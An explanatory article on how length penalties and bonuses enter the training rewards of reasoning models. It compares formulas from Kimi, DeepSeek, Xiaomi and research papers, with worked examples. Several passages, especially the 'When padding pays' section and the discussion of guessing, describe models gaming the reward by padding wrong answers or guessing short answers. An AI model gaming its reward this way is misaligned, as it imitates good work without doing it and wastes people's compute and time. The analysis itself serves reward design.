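# Length penalties and length bonuses as competing terms in reasoning-model rewards

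## How reasoning models are rewarded, and why length enters the reward

Length penalties and length bonuses are terms that developers add to a reasoning model's training reward to make its responses shorter or longer. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) attributes the gains of such models in mathematics and programming to these long chains.

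Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and each training update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of the score depends on whether the answer is right. The score also includes a length term, which can favour a different response to the same problem than the correctness term does.

Length is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A language model produces its response one token at a time, and each token takes computation, so longer responses cost more and take longer to arrive. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, switching on extended thinking in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiplies its output tokens by 10 to 20. The same analysis attributes part of the advantage of reasoning models to this extra length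 and only part to their training.

### The correctness term

Training starts with a set of problems with known answers. For each problem, the model samples several responses, which differ because it chooses each token partly at random. Each complete response, including the reasoning and the answer, is called a rollout. The rollouts for the same problem form a group.

A program then checks each final answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on training R1, a mathematics rollout earns 1 if its answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model must put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so the program can find it. For programming problems, the program runs the code against test cases. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on a reasoning model, describes the same reward of 1 or 0. Where answers are free-form, a separately trained model judges whether they match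 the reference.

This part of the reward is the correctness term. It ignores the quality of the reasoning, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as a careful derivation. To avoid rewarding guesses, the Kimi team dropped multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from its training set, along with general questions that a model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning. Guessing matters more once length enters the reward, because a guess is the shortest way to reach a right answer.

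Training also sets a token limit on each response. When a rollout reaches the limit, generation stops, usually before the final answer. Without a final answer, the rollout can't earn a reward for correctness.

### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 1 on a problem that the model nearly always solves carries little information. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, which is roughly the expected reward. The result, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the training update.

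Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older of the two algorithms discussed here, gets its baseline from a value model, a second network trained to predict the final reward from a partly written response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), another DeepSeek paper, points out that this network is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it substantially increases the memory and computation required. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that the final reward is hard to predict partway through long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict its early steps.

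Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does away with the value model and uses the group itself as the baseline. For rollout i with reward r_i, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This calculation is group normalization. Suppose a model samples four rollouts for one problem and only the second is right:

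| Rollout | Tokens | Answer | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 5,800 | right | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 900 | wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 3,400 | wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The one right answer gets a strong push upward, and the three wrong answers each get the same push downward. Implementations differ slightly because, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, there is more than one convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of the squared deviations by three instead of four gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5, with the same signs and order as before.

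The update then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. A clipping rule discourages large changes in any single update. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so tokens in the step that solved the problem get the same credit as tokens in a paragraph of padding after it. The advantages were calculated without using the token counts in the table.

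If all four rollouts had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been 0. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that such a group contributes no update, apart from the effect of a separate term that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself. The training set-up in that paper updates the model only after collecting enough rollouts with nonzero advantages. When the reward depends on correctness alone, the model therefore learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

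Some systems, such as *Kimi k1.5*, subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. This matters once the reward includes a length term, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward.

### Why developers want control over length

The length of responses can change a good deal during training even when the reward is just 1 or 0 and doesn't count tokens. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning alone. Its responses grew steadily, until its reasoning ran to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Meanwhile, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At step 8,200 DeepSeek raised the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536, and both length and performance jumped. The Kimi team also saw responses lengthen.

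Some of this growth is clearly useful, since a longer response leaves room to check a result or try a second approach, but some of it may not be. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) attributes unnecessary length to the lack of any training signal that favours concise reasoning, since a right answer receives a reward of 1 whether it took 500 tokens or 15,000. The update rule may also affect length, even when the reward has no length term. *OR Else* cites work that found a bias in GRPO that can favour longer responses, and corrected it in a variant called Dr. GRPO. PPO may have the opposite effect, because it usually applies a small penalty at each token for diverging from a reference model, and *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the sum of these penalties may limit length.

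Developers most often add a length term to the reward to limit computation. Each R1-Zero update step used 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 problems. These could total 16.8 million tokens per step at the original token limit and twice as many at the later limit, over a run of 10,400 steps. Long responses also affect users once a model is deployed. Zhu and Li describe reasoning models that write long, redundant chains for trivial questions, which wastes computation and delays simple answers. They also cite research in which very long chains did not consistently improve accuracy. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) calls the growth in length and the computation it requires "length inflation". The term fits best when accuracy does not rise enough to justify the extra length, since most developers would gladly accept growth like R1-Zero's, which came with higher accuracy.

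Developers also use length control to make different products from similar training. In December 2025, DeepSeek (2025) presented its V3.2 model as a balance between reasoning and length, alongside a variant, V3.2-Speciale, that was stronger on complex tasks and used more tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the next-generation V4 models have three modes of reasoning effort, and DeepSeek trained each mode using reinforcement learning with a different length penalty and context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once).

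The opposite motive is to get a model to reason more, or at least to control how much its reasoning grows. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with PPO on competition mathematics, at first with a plain reward of 1 for a right answer. Both models wrote longer and longer responses until they hit the 16,000-token limit. Accuracy then fell, at some points in training to nearly zero, because more and more rollouts ended before they reached an answer.

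The share of responses that exceeded the limit eventually levelled off below 100%, which Yeo and colleagues read as a sign that the limit was acting as an implicit length penalty. This penalty was crude because it had no effect until a response was already too long. The researchers replaced the plain reward with one that changes smoothly with length. Right answers earn more when they are short, and wrong answers lose less when they are long. The rationale was that a model that is likely to fail should think for longer before it answers.

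### Adding a length term

Rewards with several parts were common before length became a concern. *DeepSeek-R1* gives equal weight to a reward for accuracy and a reward for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. A later stage of training adds a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. This made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance, an early sign that a term with a sensible purpose can reduce accuracy.

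A reward with a length term usually takes the same additive form:

r_i = c_i + w × ℓ_i

Here c_i is the correctness term, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The length term ℓ_i depends on the number of tokens in rollout i, and w is its weight, a positive number the developer chooses. ℓ_i is a length penalty if it falls as the response gets longer and a length bonus if it rises. Some designs use different length terms for right and wrong answers.

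*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) uses a simple length penalty, minus the response length divided by the maximum length. The penalty ranges from 0 to −1 and has a weight of 0.5. On Flawed Fictions, a task with yes-or-no answers about stories, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this penalty gave shorter responses and performed better. According to the paper, length and performance will probably be harder to balance in long-form writing.

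*INTELLECT-2* (2025) uses a length term with no fixed preference for short or long responses. The prompt asks the model to think for a stated number of tokens, such as 2,000 or 6,000, and the reward falls by a weight times the distance between that target and the actual length. Whether a weight is large or small depends on the range of the length term it multiplies. Here the distance is in tokens, so with a weight of 0.001, a response that missed its target by 1,000 tokens would lose a full point, as much as a right answer earns.

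A reward can also multiply the correctness and length terms instead of adding them. *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a reward as its baseline. A rollout earns 1 if it is correct and no longer than a target of 4,000 tokens, and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer that exceeds the target scores the same as a wrong one.

The four rollouts in the table show what an additive penalty does. With a maximum length of 8,000 tokens and the penalty from the narrative study, which has a weight of 0.5, the right answer, at 5,800 tokens, now earns 0.64. The wrong answers earn −0.06, −0.13 and −0.21, from shortest to longest. The right answer still ranks first, and length affects only the order of the wrong ones. With a weight of 3, the right answer earns −1.18, less than two of the three wrong answers, and the 900-token wrong answer ranks first at −0.34.

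Since this length term never falls below −1, any weight under 1 keeps the reward for every right answer above the reward for every wrong one. That ordering doesn't guarantee that a small weight is safe, because training uses advantages, which also depend on the gaps between rewards and on which rollouts are in the same group. When all the answers in a group are wrong, the correctness term cancels out and only the differences in length remain. In the mixed group above, the only right answer is also the longest, so the correctness term raises the advantage of the 5,800-token rollout while the length term raises that of the 900-token one.

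## How length penalties are computed: Kimi k1.5 and its relatives

*Kimi k1.5* computes its length penalty by comparing each rollout with the others in its group, whereas the narrative study measures every response against one maximum length. Moonshot AI added the penalty to curb the growth in length during training, partly because, according to its report, people often dislike overlong reasoning.

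### The rule, step by step

The calculation starts with the lengths of the shortest and longest rollouts in the group, min_len and max_len. Right and wrong answers both count here. Each rollout of length len then gets the value

λ = 0.5 − (len − min_len) / (max_len − min_len)

The fraction is 0 for the shortest rollout and 1 for the longest, so λ falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and passes through 0 halfway between the two lengths. A right answer receives λ as its length term. A wrong answer receives min(0, λ), so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. If all the rollouts have the same length, the length term is 0 for each. The last step multiplies the length term by a weight and adds it to the correctness term.

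Here is the rule applied to a group of four, with a weight of 0.2 chosen for illustration:

| Tokens | Answer | λ | Length term | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | wrong | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 | right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5,000 | wrong | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The 2,000-token answer shows why wrong answers need a separate rule. Its λ is positive, so without the min(0, λ) step the model would get a small reward for a short wrong answer. The step doesn't completely remove the preference for short wrong answers. If all four answers had been wrong, their length terms would have been 0, 0, 0 and −0.5. The longest would have scored below the group's average and the other three above it, so the update would still have favoured the shorter answers.

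### What follows from the formula

A wrong answer earns at most 0 and a right answer earns at least 1 minus half the weight, so a wrong answer can outscore a right one only if the weight exceeds 2. For the uniform penalty in the narrative study, the limit is 1. In the group of four from the previous section, the only right answer was the longest, at 5,800 tokens. Under the Kimi rule with a weight of 0.5, it would earn 0.75 and the best wrong answer would earn 0.

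The formula does not depend on the absolute size of the differences in length. Four correct answers of 2,000, 2,003, 2,007 and 2,010 tokens receive length terms of 0.5, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.5, and so do four correct answers of 2,000, 5,000, 9,000 and 12,000 tokens. A developer gains a good deal from saving 10,000 tokens and almost nothing from saving ten, yet the length term spans a full point in both groups. When the lengths are nearly equal, it mostly rewards accidental differences in wording.

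Because λ depends on a response's length relative to the others in its group, the pressure towards brevity continues however short the responses become. If the model learns to halve all its responses, the longest one in each group still gets a λ of −0.5, unless all the responses in the group are the same length. A developer who uses this rule has to decide when the responses are short enough and stop training there.

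One rollout of unusual length can also distort the comparison among the rest. Suppose a group has correct answers of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, and a fourth rollout of 20,000. The three shorter answers receive length terms of 0.50, 0.47 and 0.45, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens lowers the term by only 0.05 before weighting. Without the fourth rollout, they would receive 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Moonshot AI's training system removes one source of such rollouts by detecting repeated sequences and stopping generation early, and it can add a separate penalty for the repetition.

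A very short wrong answer can lower the reward of every right answer in its group. If right answers of 5,000, 5,500 and 6,000 tokens share a group with a wrong guess of 50 tokens, their length terms are −0.33, −0.42 and −0.5. All three are negative because the guess sets the lower end of the length scale. If the length term has a small weight, the right answers still score far above the guess. Several later designs avoid the problem by comparing the lengths of right answers only with those of other right answers.

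### How Moonshot AI used the penalty

In preliminary experiments, the Kimi team found that the penalty could slow early training, so they trained without a length term at first and then applied a constant one for the rest of the run. *Kimi k1.5* calls this a gradual warm-up, but the schedule it describes turns the penalty on all at once. The paper doesn't report the penalty's weight or when the switch happened, so another team can copy the formula but can't match the penalty's strength.

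In arguing against using a value model, the Kimi k1.5 team says that a wrong step can be worth exploring, because a model that goes wrong, recovers and reaches the right answer learns to work by trial and error. These detours take tokens. A length penalty applied before the model has learned to recover from its mistakes might therefore do harm by discouraging attempts the model could learn from.

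The team also used the penalty in a second phase of reinforcement learning, which it calls long2short. It took a model from the main run that balanced performance and token use well, then trained it further with the length penalty and a much lower token limit. The lower limit penalizes any response that runs past the desired length, including some that would have been right.

The resulting short model scored 60.8% on the 2024 AIME, averaged over eight runs, with a mean response of 3,272 tokens. Kimi's long-reasoning model scored 16.7 points higher, at 77.5%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which don't write out long reasoning, scored only 39.2% and 9.3%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the shortest model from the same phase scored 88.2%, compared with 96.2% for the long-reasoning model.

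Moonshot AI compared this phase with three ways to shorten responses that take less compute. The first averaged the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short one, with no further training. The second sampled eight responses to each question and fine-tuned the model on the shortest correct one. The third used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The better response was the shortest correct one, and the worse was a longer response that was either incorrect or at least 1.5 times as long. Reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy for the number of tokens used.

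That comparison is evidence for the long2short phase as a whole, but weaker evidence for the penalty formula, because the phase also used a lower token limit, which shortens responses by itself. The report's ablation experiments, which change one part of the training at a time, cover model size, sampling strategy and the use of negative updates for wrong answers, but not the length penalty.

### Other ways to penalize length

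Other length penalties differ mainly in what they compare a response with and in how they treat wrong answers. The simplest alternative to a uniform penalty is to penalize only responses near the token limit, as DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, does. In its published settings, the penalty begins at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily until it reaches −1 at 20,480. Below that range, this penalty gives the model no incentive to be brief. The gradual increase is meant to discourage long responses before they reach the limit, where one extra token can turn a right answer into an unfinished one.

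ThinkPrune, another method from 2025, gives a right answer its full reward if it fits within a token limit and nothing if it doesn't, and the developer lowers the limit in stages. Within the limit, right answers of 500 and 1,900 tokens get the same reward. In *HMPO* (2026), the reward for a right answer falls along a cosine curve as the response approaches an adaptive budget, then drops to 0 at the budget. The paper multiplies this reward by the correctness term because an additive reward would still give a verbose right answer a full point. A right answer over the budget therefore gets the same reward as a wrong one, so the paper's description of the design as putting correctness first and length second doesn't hold for those responses.

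According to *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Arora and Zanette (2025) standardize each response's length by expressing it as a number of standard deviations from the average for the same problem. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, then converts the result to a value between 0 and 1, and a coefficient, α, sets how much of the reward that value can remove. Much as in the Kimi formula, one extreme rollout shrinks the differences among the rest, here because it enlarges the standard deviation. The method also ignores absolute length, as Kimi's does, and Ling and colleagues object to this.

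They object that problems differ in how much reasoning they need. If responses to an easy problem run from 300 to 600 tokens, the longer ones are probably wasteful. If responses to a hard problem run from 7,000 to 10,000, the extra tokens may be useful, yet standardization gives both groups the same spread. They instead propose a "powered" penalty, under which a right answer of length L earns 1 + α / L^γ and a wrong answer earns 0. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, going from 300 to 600 tokens lowers the reward for a right answer by 0.068, while going from 7,000 to 10,000 lowers it by 0.008. The penalty therefore weakens on long responses without any explicit measure of difficulty.

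The approach assumes that length is a fair guide to difficulty, which isn't true when a model gives a long answer to an easy problem. Very short answers can also earn very high rewards. With the same settings, a correct 16-token answer earns 2. Differences in reward among long responses stay small only if the training algorithm doesn't rescale them. Ling and colleagues used an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts without dividing by the standard deviation.

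L1, also from 2025, compares length with a target stated in the prompt, as INTELLECT-2 does. Its basic version subtracts 0.0003 from the reward for every token the response is above or below the target. The term therefore rewards added length until the response reaches the target and penalizes it after that.

In the table, L is the response length and c is the correctness term, 1 or 0:

| Type | Reward | Length compared with | Wrong answers |
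|---|---|---|---|
| Group range (*Kimi k1.5*) | c + w × λ for right answers, c + w × min(0, λ) for wrong ones | Shortest and longest rollouts in the group | Lose reward if in the longer half of the range, never gain |
| Uniform linear (narrative study) | c − w × L / maximum | Fixed maximum length | Same penalty as right answers |
| Sliding (DAPO) | c − penalty, which rises from 0 to 1 in a band below the limit | Token limit | Same penalty as right answers |
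| Hard cut-off (ThinkPrune) | c if L is within the limit, otherwise 0 | Token limit, lowered in stages | Always 0 |
| Standardized (Arora and Zanette) | c × (1 − α × sigmoid of standardized L) | Average and spread of lengths for the same problem | Always 0 |
| Powered (Ling and colleagues) | c × (1 + α / L^γ) | Nothing; depends on L alone | Always 0 |
| Target length (L1) | c − α × distance between L and target | Length requested in the prompt | Same penalty as right answers |

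The differences are easier to see when each rule scores the group from the start of this section. The settings below are illustrative, and the standardized row uses the average and spread of the two right answers:

| Rule and settings | 1,000 tokens, right | 2,000 tokens, wrong | 3,000 tokens, right | 5,000 tokens, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group range, weight 0.2 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
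| Uniform linear, maximum 8,000, weight 0.5 | 0.94 | −0.13 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Sliding, from 4,000 to 6,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Hard cut-off at 2,500 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standardized, α = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Powered, α = 4, γ = 0.5 | 1.13 | 0 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Target 2,000, α = 0.0003 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.90 |

Of these rules, only the hard cut-off removes the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. The uniform, sliding and target rules subtract the same amount from right and wrong answers of the same length, so among wrong answers the uniform rule always favours the shortest. The standardized and powered rules give all wrong answers the same reward.

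Ling and colleagues compared the powered and standardized penalties directly. They trained two small reasoning models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 3,200 grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, with eight rollouts per problem and a limit of 2,000 tokens. They then tested the models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, and averaged the results of three training runs. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

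| Penalty | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92.6% | 1,629 | 92.4% | 4,141 | 54.7% | 12,816 |
| Standardized | 89.2% | 226 | 90.7% | 2,329 | 48.7% | 9,721 |
| Powered | 90.1% | 218 | 91.3% | 1,906 | 55.7% | 9,056 |

Both penalties removed more than 85% of the tokens on GSM8K and lowered accuracy there by a few points. On the AIME, only the standardized penalty reduced accuracy, which fits the argument about hard problems. This evidence is weak, however, because the AIME has only 30 problems, so the seven-point gap between the two methods amounts to about two problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed almost no gap on the AIME, scoring 33.3% with the standardized penalty and 33.7% with the powered one, though the powered penalty used fewer tokens.

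### What developers report using

Moonshot AI has since moved to explicit token budgets. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a problem it calls length-overfitting, in which models trained under rigid budgets often failed to use extra tokens when later given them, and cut their reasoning short on hard problems. The company's remedy, Toggle, switches between two rewards after a fixed number of training iterations. In one phase, a correct answer gets no reward if it exceeds the budget for its problem. In the other, the reward depends only on correctness, and the model can write up to the full token limit.

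The budget is a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct answers to the same problem, estimated once at the start of training and then fixed. Unlike the k1.5 rule, it gives a response no further reward for being shorter once it fits the budget. The budget applies only to problems on which the model's average accuracy has reached a threshold, so there is no length pressure on problems the model usually fails.

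Moonshot AI tested Toggle on its K2 Thinking model. Output fell by 25 to 30% on average with a negligible effect on performance, and the model wrote fewer repeated checks and mechanical calculations. Training only on mathematics and programming also shortened responses on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two broader tests of knowledge and reasoning, with a marginal loss of accuracy. These results show that the combined recipe works, but they don't separate the effect of alternating from that of the budget, because the published comparison doesn't include a model trained under the same budget throughout.

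Xiaomi still compares rollouts within a group, but with several restrictions. The penalty in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on a family of models trained largely on coding and other agent tasks, applies only to successful rollouts, and only in groups whose success rate exceeds a threshold. It takes a percentile of the successful lengths as the reference length, ref, and subtracts

X × [clip((len / ref − 1 − δ) / (s − δ), 0, 1)]^γ

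Here clip keeps the value between 0 and 1, X is the largest possible deduction, δ is the excess length that goes unpunished, s is the excess at which the deduction reaches its maximum, and γ shapes the curve between δ and s. The report gives no values. With a reference of 2,000 tokens, δ = 0.2, s = 1, γ = 1 and X = 0.3, for example, a response of up to 2,400 tokens loses nothing, one of 3,200 loses 0.15, and one of 4,000 or more loses 0.3. The tolerance matters most when lengths are nearly equal. Ten tokens over the 2,000-token reference bring no deduction here, whereas in the Kimi formula ten extra tokens can lower the reward by a full point before weighting. The cap on the deduction and the use of a percentile also keep one very long rollout from setting the scale for the others.

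According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the penalty improves generalization and curbs rapid growth in length, while the success threshold leaves room to explore on hard problems. Even with the penalty, total token use generally rose along with benchmark scores. Xiaomi used other restraints as well. It averaged the training loss by problem instead of by token, partly to keep length from growing too fast, and used a grading model to shift credit among passing solutions towards those with better and more minimal code changes. In a separate comparison without that grading, token counts grew rapidly and more rollouts hit the length limit. The report doesn't isolate how much the length penalty contributed.

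*FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, penalizes length only beyond a fixed allowance of N tokens. A completed, successful rollout of n tokens receives a reward of 1 up to the allowance and 1 − α × ln(n / N) beyond it, so each doubling of length past the allowance lowers the reward by about 0.69 × α. Failed rollouts receive 0 at any length. A rollout that solves the task but reaches a limit on tokens, turns or time receives partial credit of 0.5, which replaces what the report calls the conventional sliding penalty near the limit.

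Before it applies the length penalty, FrogNano's training discards groups in which every rollout has the same task reward. *MiMo-V2.6* also selects groups by success rate first. If the penalty were applied before this filtering, rewards in a group where every rollout succeeds would differ only because of length, and the model would be updated on that difference alone.

Other developers, including Moonshot AI with its latest flagship model, Kimi K3, now tie length to an effort level that the user selects. At launch, Kimi (2026) set maximum thinking effort as the default and promised low- and high-effort modes in later updates. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the full report, describes nine teacher models, one for each combination of three reasoning intensities and three domains, whose abilities Moonshot AI then distilled into a single model.

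DeepSeek gives a formula for its version. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) replaces DeepSeek-V4's three effort modes with an effort level b between 1 and 100, which appears in the prompt. For a response with ℓ reasoning tokens, the length term is

−min(C_max, k(b) × ℓ / L_norm), where k(b) = k_0 × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

L_norm is a reference length, C_max caps the deduction, and k_0 is the penalty coefficient at b_min, the lowest effort level used in training. τ controls how quickly the penalty weakens as effort rises. Raising the effort level by τ reduces the coefficient to about 37% of its previous value. Training compares rewards only among responses to the same problem at the same effort level.

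The exponential schedule comes from an economic argument. Each further token of reasoning raises the chance of solving the problem but adds a penalty of k(b) / L_norm. The best length is the point where the gain from another token no longer exceeds that penalty. If the gain shrinks exponentially with length, a penalty that falls exponentially with b makes the best length rise linearly with b, so ten more points of effort would add about the same number of tokens anywhere on the scale. DeepSeek presents this as a local approximation, which breaks down once a response reaches the cap because extra tokens there add no further penalty.

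Unlike the Xiaomi and FrogNano penalties, this length term penalizes a wrong answer as much as an equally long right one. If the correctness term is 1 or 0, any cap below 1 would still keep the reward for every right answer above that for every wrong one at the same effort level. DeepSeek doesn't give values for the cap or the other constants.

The control works well on reasoning tests. Raising effort from 25 to 100 made responses two to three times as long on all eight benchmarks in the report. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, the average response grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens and accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. On GPQA Diamond, where the model was already close to its best, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. Results for coding agents were less regular. Across two benchmarks and three sets of agent software, token use rose with every increase in effort, but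 in most cases accuracy levelled off or dipped at intermediate settings before reaching its final level.

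## The cosine reward, length bonuses and length inflation

Yeo and colleagues saw responses outgrow the token limit and accuracy fall in two runs where the reward function did not reward length. One run started from Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, and the other from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics. The researchers had first fine-tuned both on long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, so both already wrote long chains of thought. Reinforcement learning then used the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with eight rollouts per problem and up to 14,336 tokens per response.

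Length fluctuated more in the Llama run. In both runs, an unfinished rollout earned 0, the same as a finished wrong answer, so hitting the length limit barely lowered the expected reward on problems the model was likely to fail.

### How loss averaging lengthens wrong answers

Some of this growth may come from the training code. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced a length bias to a step after GRPO computes the advantages. For each rollout, GRPO sums the tokens' contributions to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) and divides by the number of tokens, so each token counts less in a longer rollout.

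If two wrong answers to the same problem have 900 and 3,400 tokens and each has an advantage of −0.58, dividing by length gives each token a weight of about −0.00064 in the short answer and about −0.00017 in the long one. The update discourages the short answer nearly four times as strongly per token, so the model drifts towards long wrong answers. Among right answers, the bias favours short ones, because their tokens are reinforced more strongly. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) concludes that training only on wrong answers encourages longer outputs, while training only on right answers encourages shorter ones.

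Yeo and colleagues used PPO. Its mathematical definition has no such division, but Liu and colleagues found the division in the PPO code of all five open-source projects they examined, including OpenRLHF, the library used for the Llama and Qwen runs. The bias may therefore have contributed to the growth in those runs, though neither paper tested this.

The proposed correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of by the length of each response. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues compared it with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using MATH problems and a reward of 1 or 0. Responses got longer under both algorithms while the reward was improving. When the improvement slowed, they kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter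 wrong answers without losing accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from changing the length division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, still recommends Dr. GRPO's changes when length gradually increases.

Growth in length is therefore poor evidence that a model is learning to reason better. *Logic-RL* (2025) describes one run in which responses kept getting longer with no gain in validation accuracy, and another in which accuracy improved while responses became slightly shorter. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model without a length term, using GRPO and GSPO, a variant that applies the clipping rule to whole responses. As responses grew, the share of distinct ten-token sequences fell, so part of the added text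 was repetition.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make responses longer. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it often shortens them even without a length penalty, especially early in training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO drove length almost to zero. When the reward also scored the reasoning steps, length grew without bound unless the reward included a length penalty. Rewarding steps probably acted as an indirect length bonus, since more steps usually take more tokens.

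### The cosine formula

The cosine reward, which replaced the plain one, favours short right answers and long wrong ones. The loss-averaging bias pushes in the same directions, so the two effects add up in training code with that bias. Yeo and colleagues also required right answers to receive more reward than wrong ones. Kimi's penalty, by contrast, lowers the reward for long wrong answers.

The researchers chose half a cosine wave for the shape because it is smooth and easy to tune. For a response of L tokens and a limit of L_max, the reward is

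R(L) = r_L + ½ (r_0 − r_L) (1 + cos(πL / L_max))

where r_0 is the reward at zero length and r_L the reward as the response approaches the limit. Right and wrong answers have separate values. In the main experiments, r_0 was 2 and r_L was 1 for right answers, while for wrong answers r_0 was −10 and r_L was 0. A response that reached the limit earned −10.

The formula printed in the paper, combined with the order in which the main text lists its arguments, swaps the two ends of the curve. It would pay more for long right answers and less for long wrong ones, the opposite of what the researchers intended. The version above follows their definitions of r_0 and r_L. With a limit of 14,336 tokens, it gives these rewards:

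| Response length | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 tokens | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 tokens | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 tokens | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just below 14,336 tokens | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 tokens | −10.00 | −10.00 |

The reward for a wrong answer varies ten times as much with length as the reward for a right one. Near the middle of the length range, 1,000 extra tokens raise a wrong answer's reward by about 1.1, while a right answer's reward falls by only 1 over the entire range.

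### When padding pays

A model that is deciding whether to stop doesn't know for certain whether its answer is right. Suppose the chance is p. The expected reward, meaning the average over many such attempts, is then

- at half the limit: 1.5p − 5(1 − p) = 6.5p − 5
- just below the limit: 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the longer response has the higher expected reward when p > 6.5p − 5, which simplifies to p < 10/11, or about 0.91. The calculation uses the same p for both lengths, so below this threshold the model gains by padding even if the extra tokens do not improve the answer.

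The threshold is the same for any two lengths below the limit. Let s = ½(1 + cos(πL / L_max)), which falls from 1 to 0 as the response grows. The expected reward is p + s(11p − 10). If p is below 10/11, then 11p − 10 is negative, so writing more lowers s and always raises the expected reward.

If the model has a 50% chance of being right (p = 0.5), its expected reward is −1.75 at half the length limit and 0.5 just below the limit, so padding raises the expected reward by 2.25. To gain as much through better reasoning at half the limit, the model would have to raise its chance of being right to about 85%.

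The reward of −10 at the limit discourages padding only when the model risks reaching the limit. For the same p, stopping at three-quarters of the limit gives an expected reward of −0.16, which is already most of the gain from padding. Even with a 20% risk of hitting the limit, padding nearly to the limit would have an expected reward of −1.6, compared with −1.75 for stopping halfway.

Padding a wrong answer raises its reward, even though every right answer below the length limit gets a higher reward than any wrong one. The lowest reward for a right answer is 1, and the highest for a wrong one is 0. The formula gives 3,000 tokens of checking the same reward as 3,000 tokens of repetition, unless the checking changes the answer.

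### Results with different reward settings

Yeo and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned Llama model with the cosine reward and with the plain reward. They found that length and training accuracy were more stable with the cosine reward, and benchmark results improved.

However, the new reward in that comparison added both the cosine curve and a 10-point penalty for hitting the limit, whereas the plain reward had treated an unfinished response like any other failure. The penalty alone might account for much of the stability. All these runs used PPO, so the rewards did not pass through group normalization.

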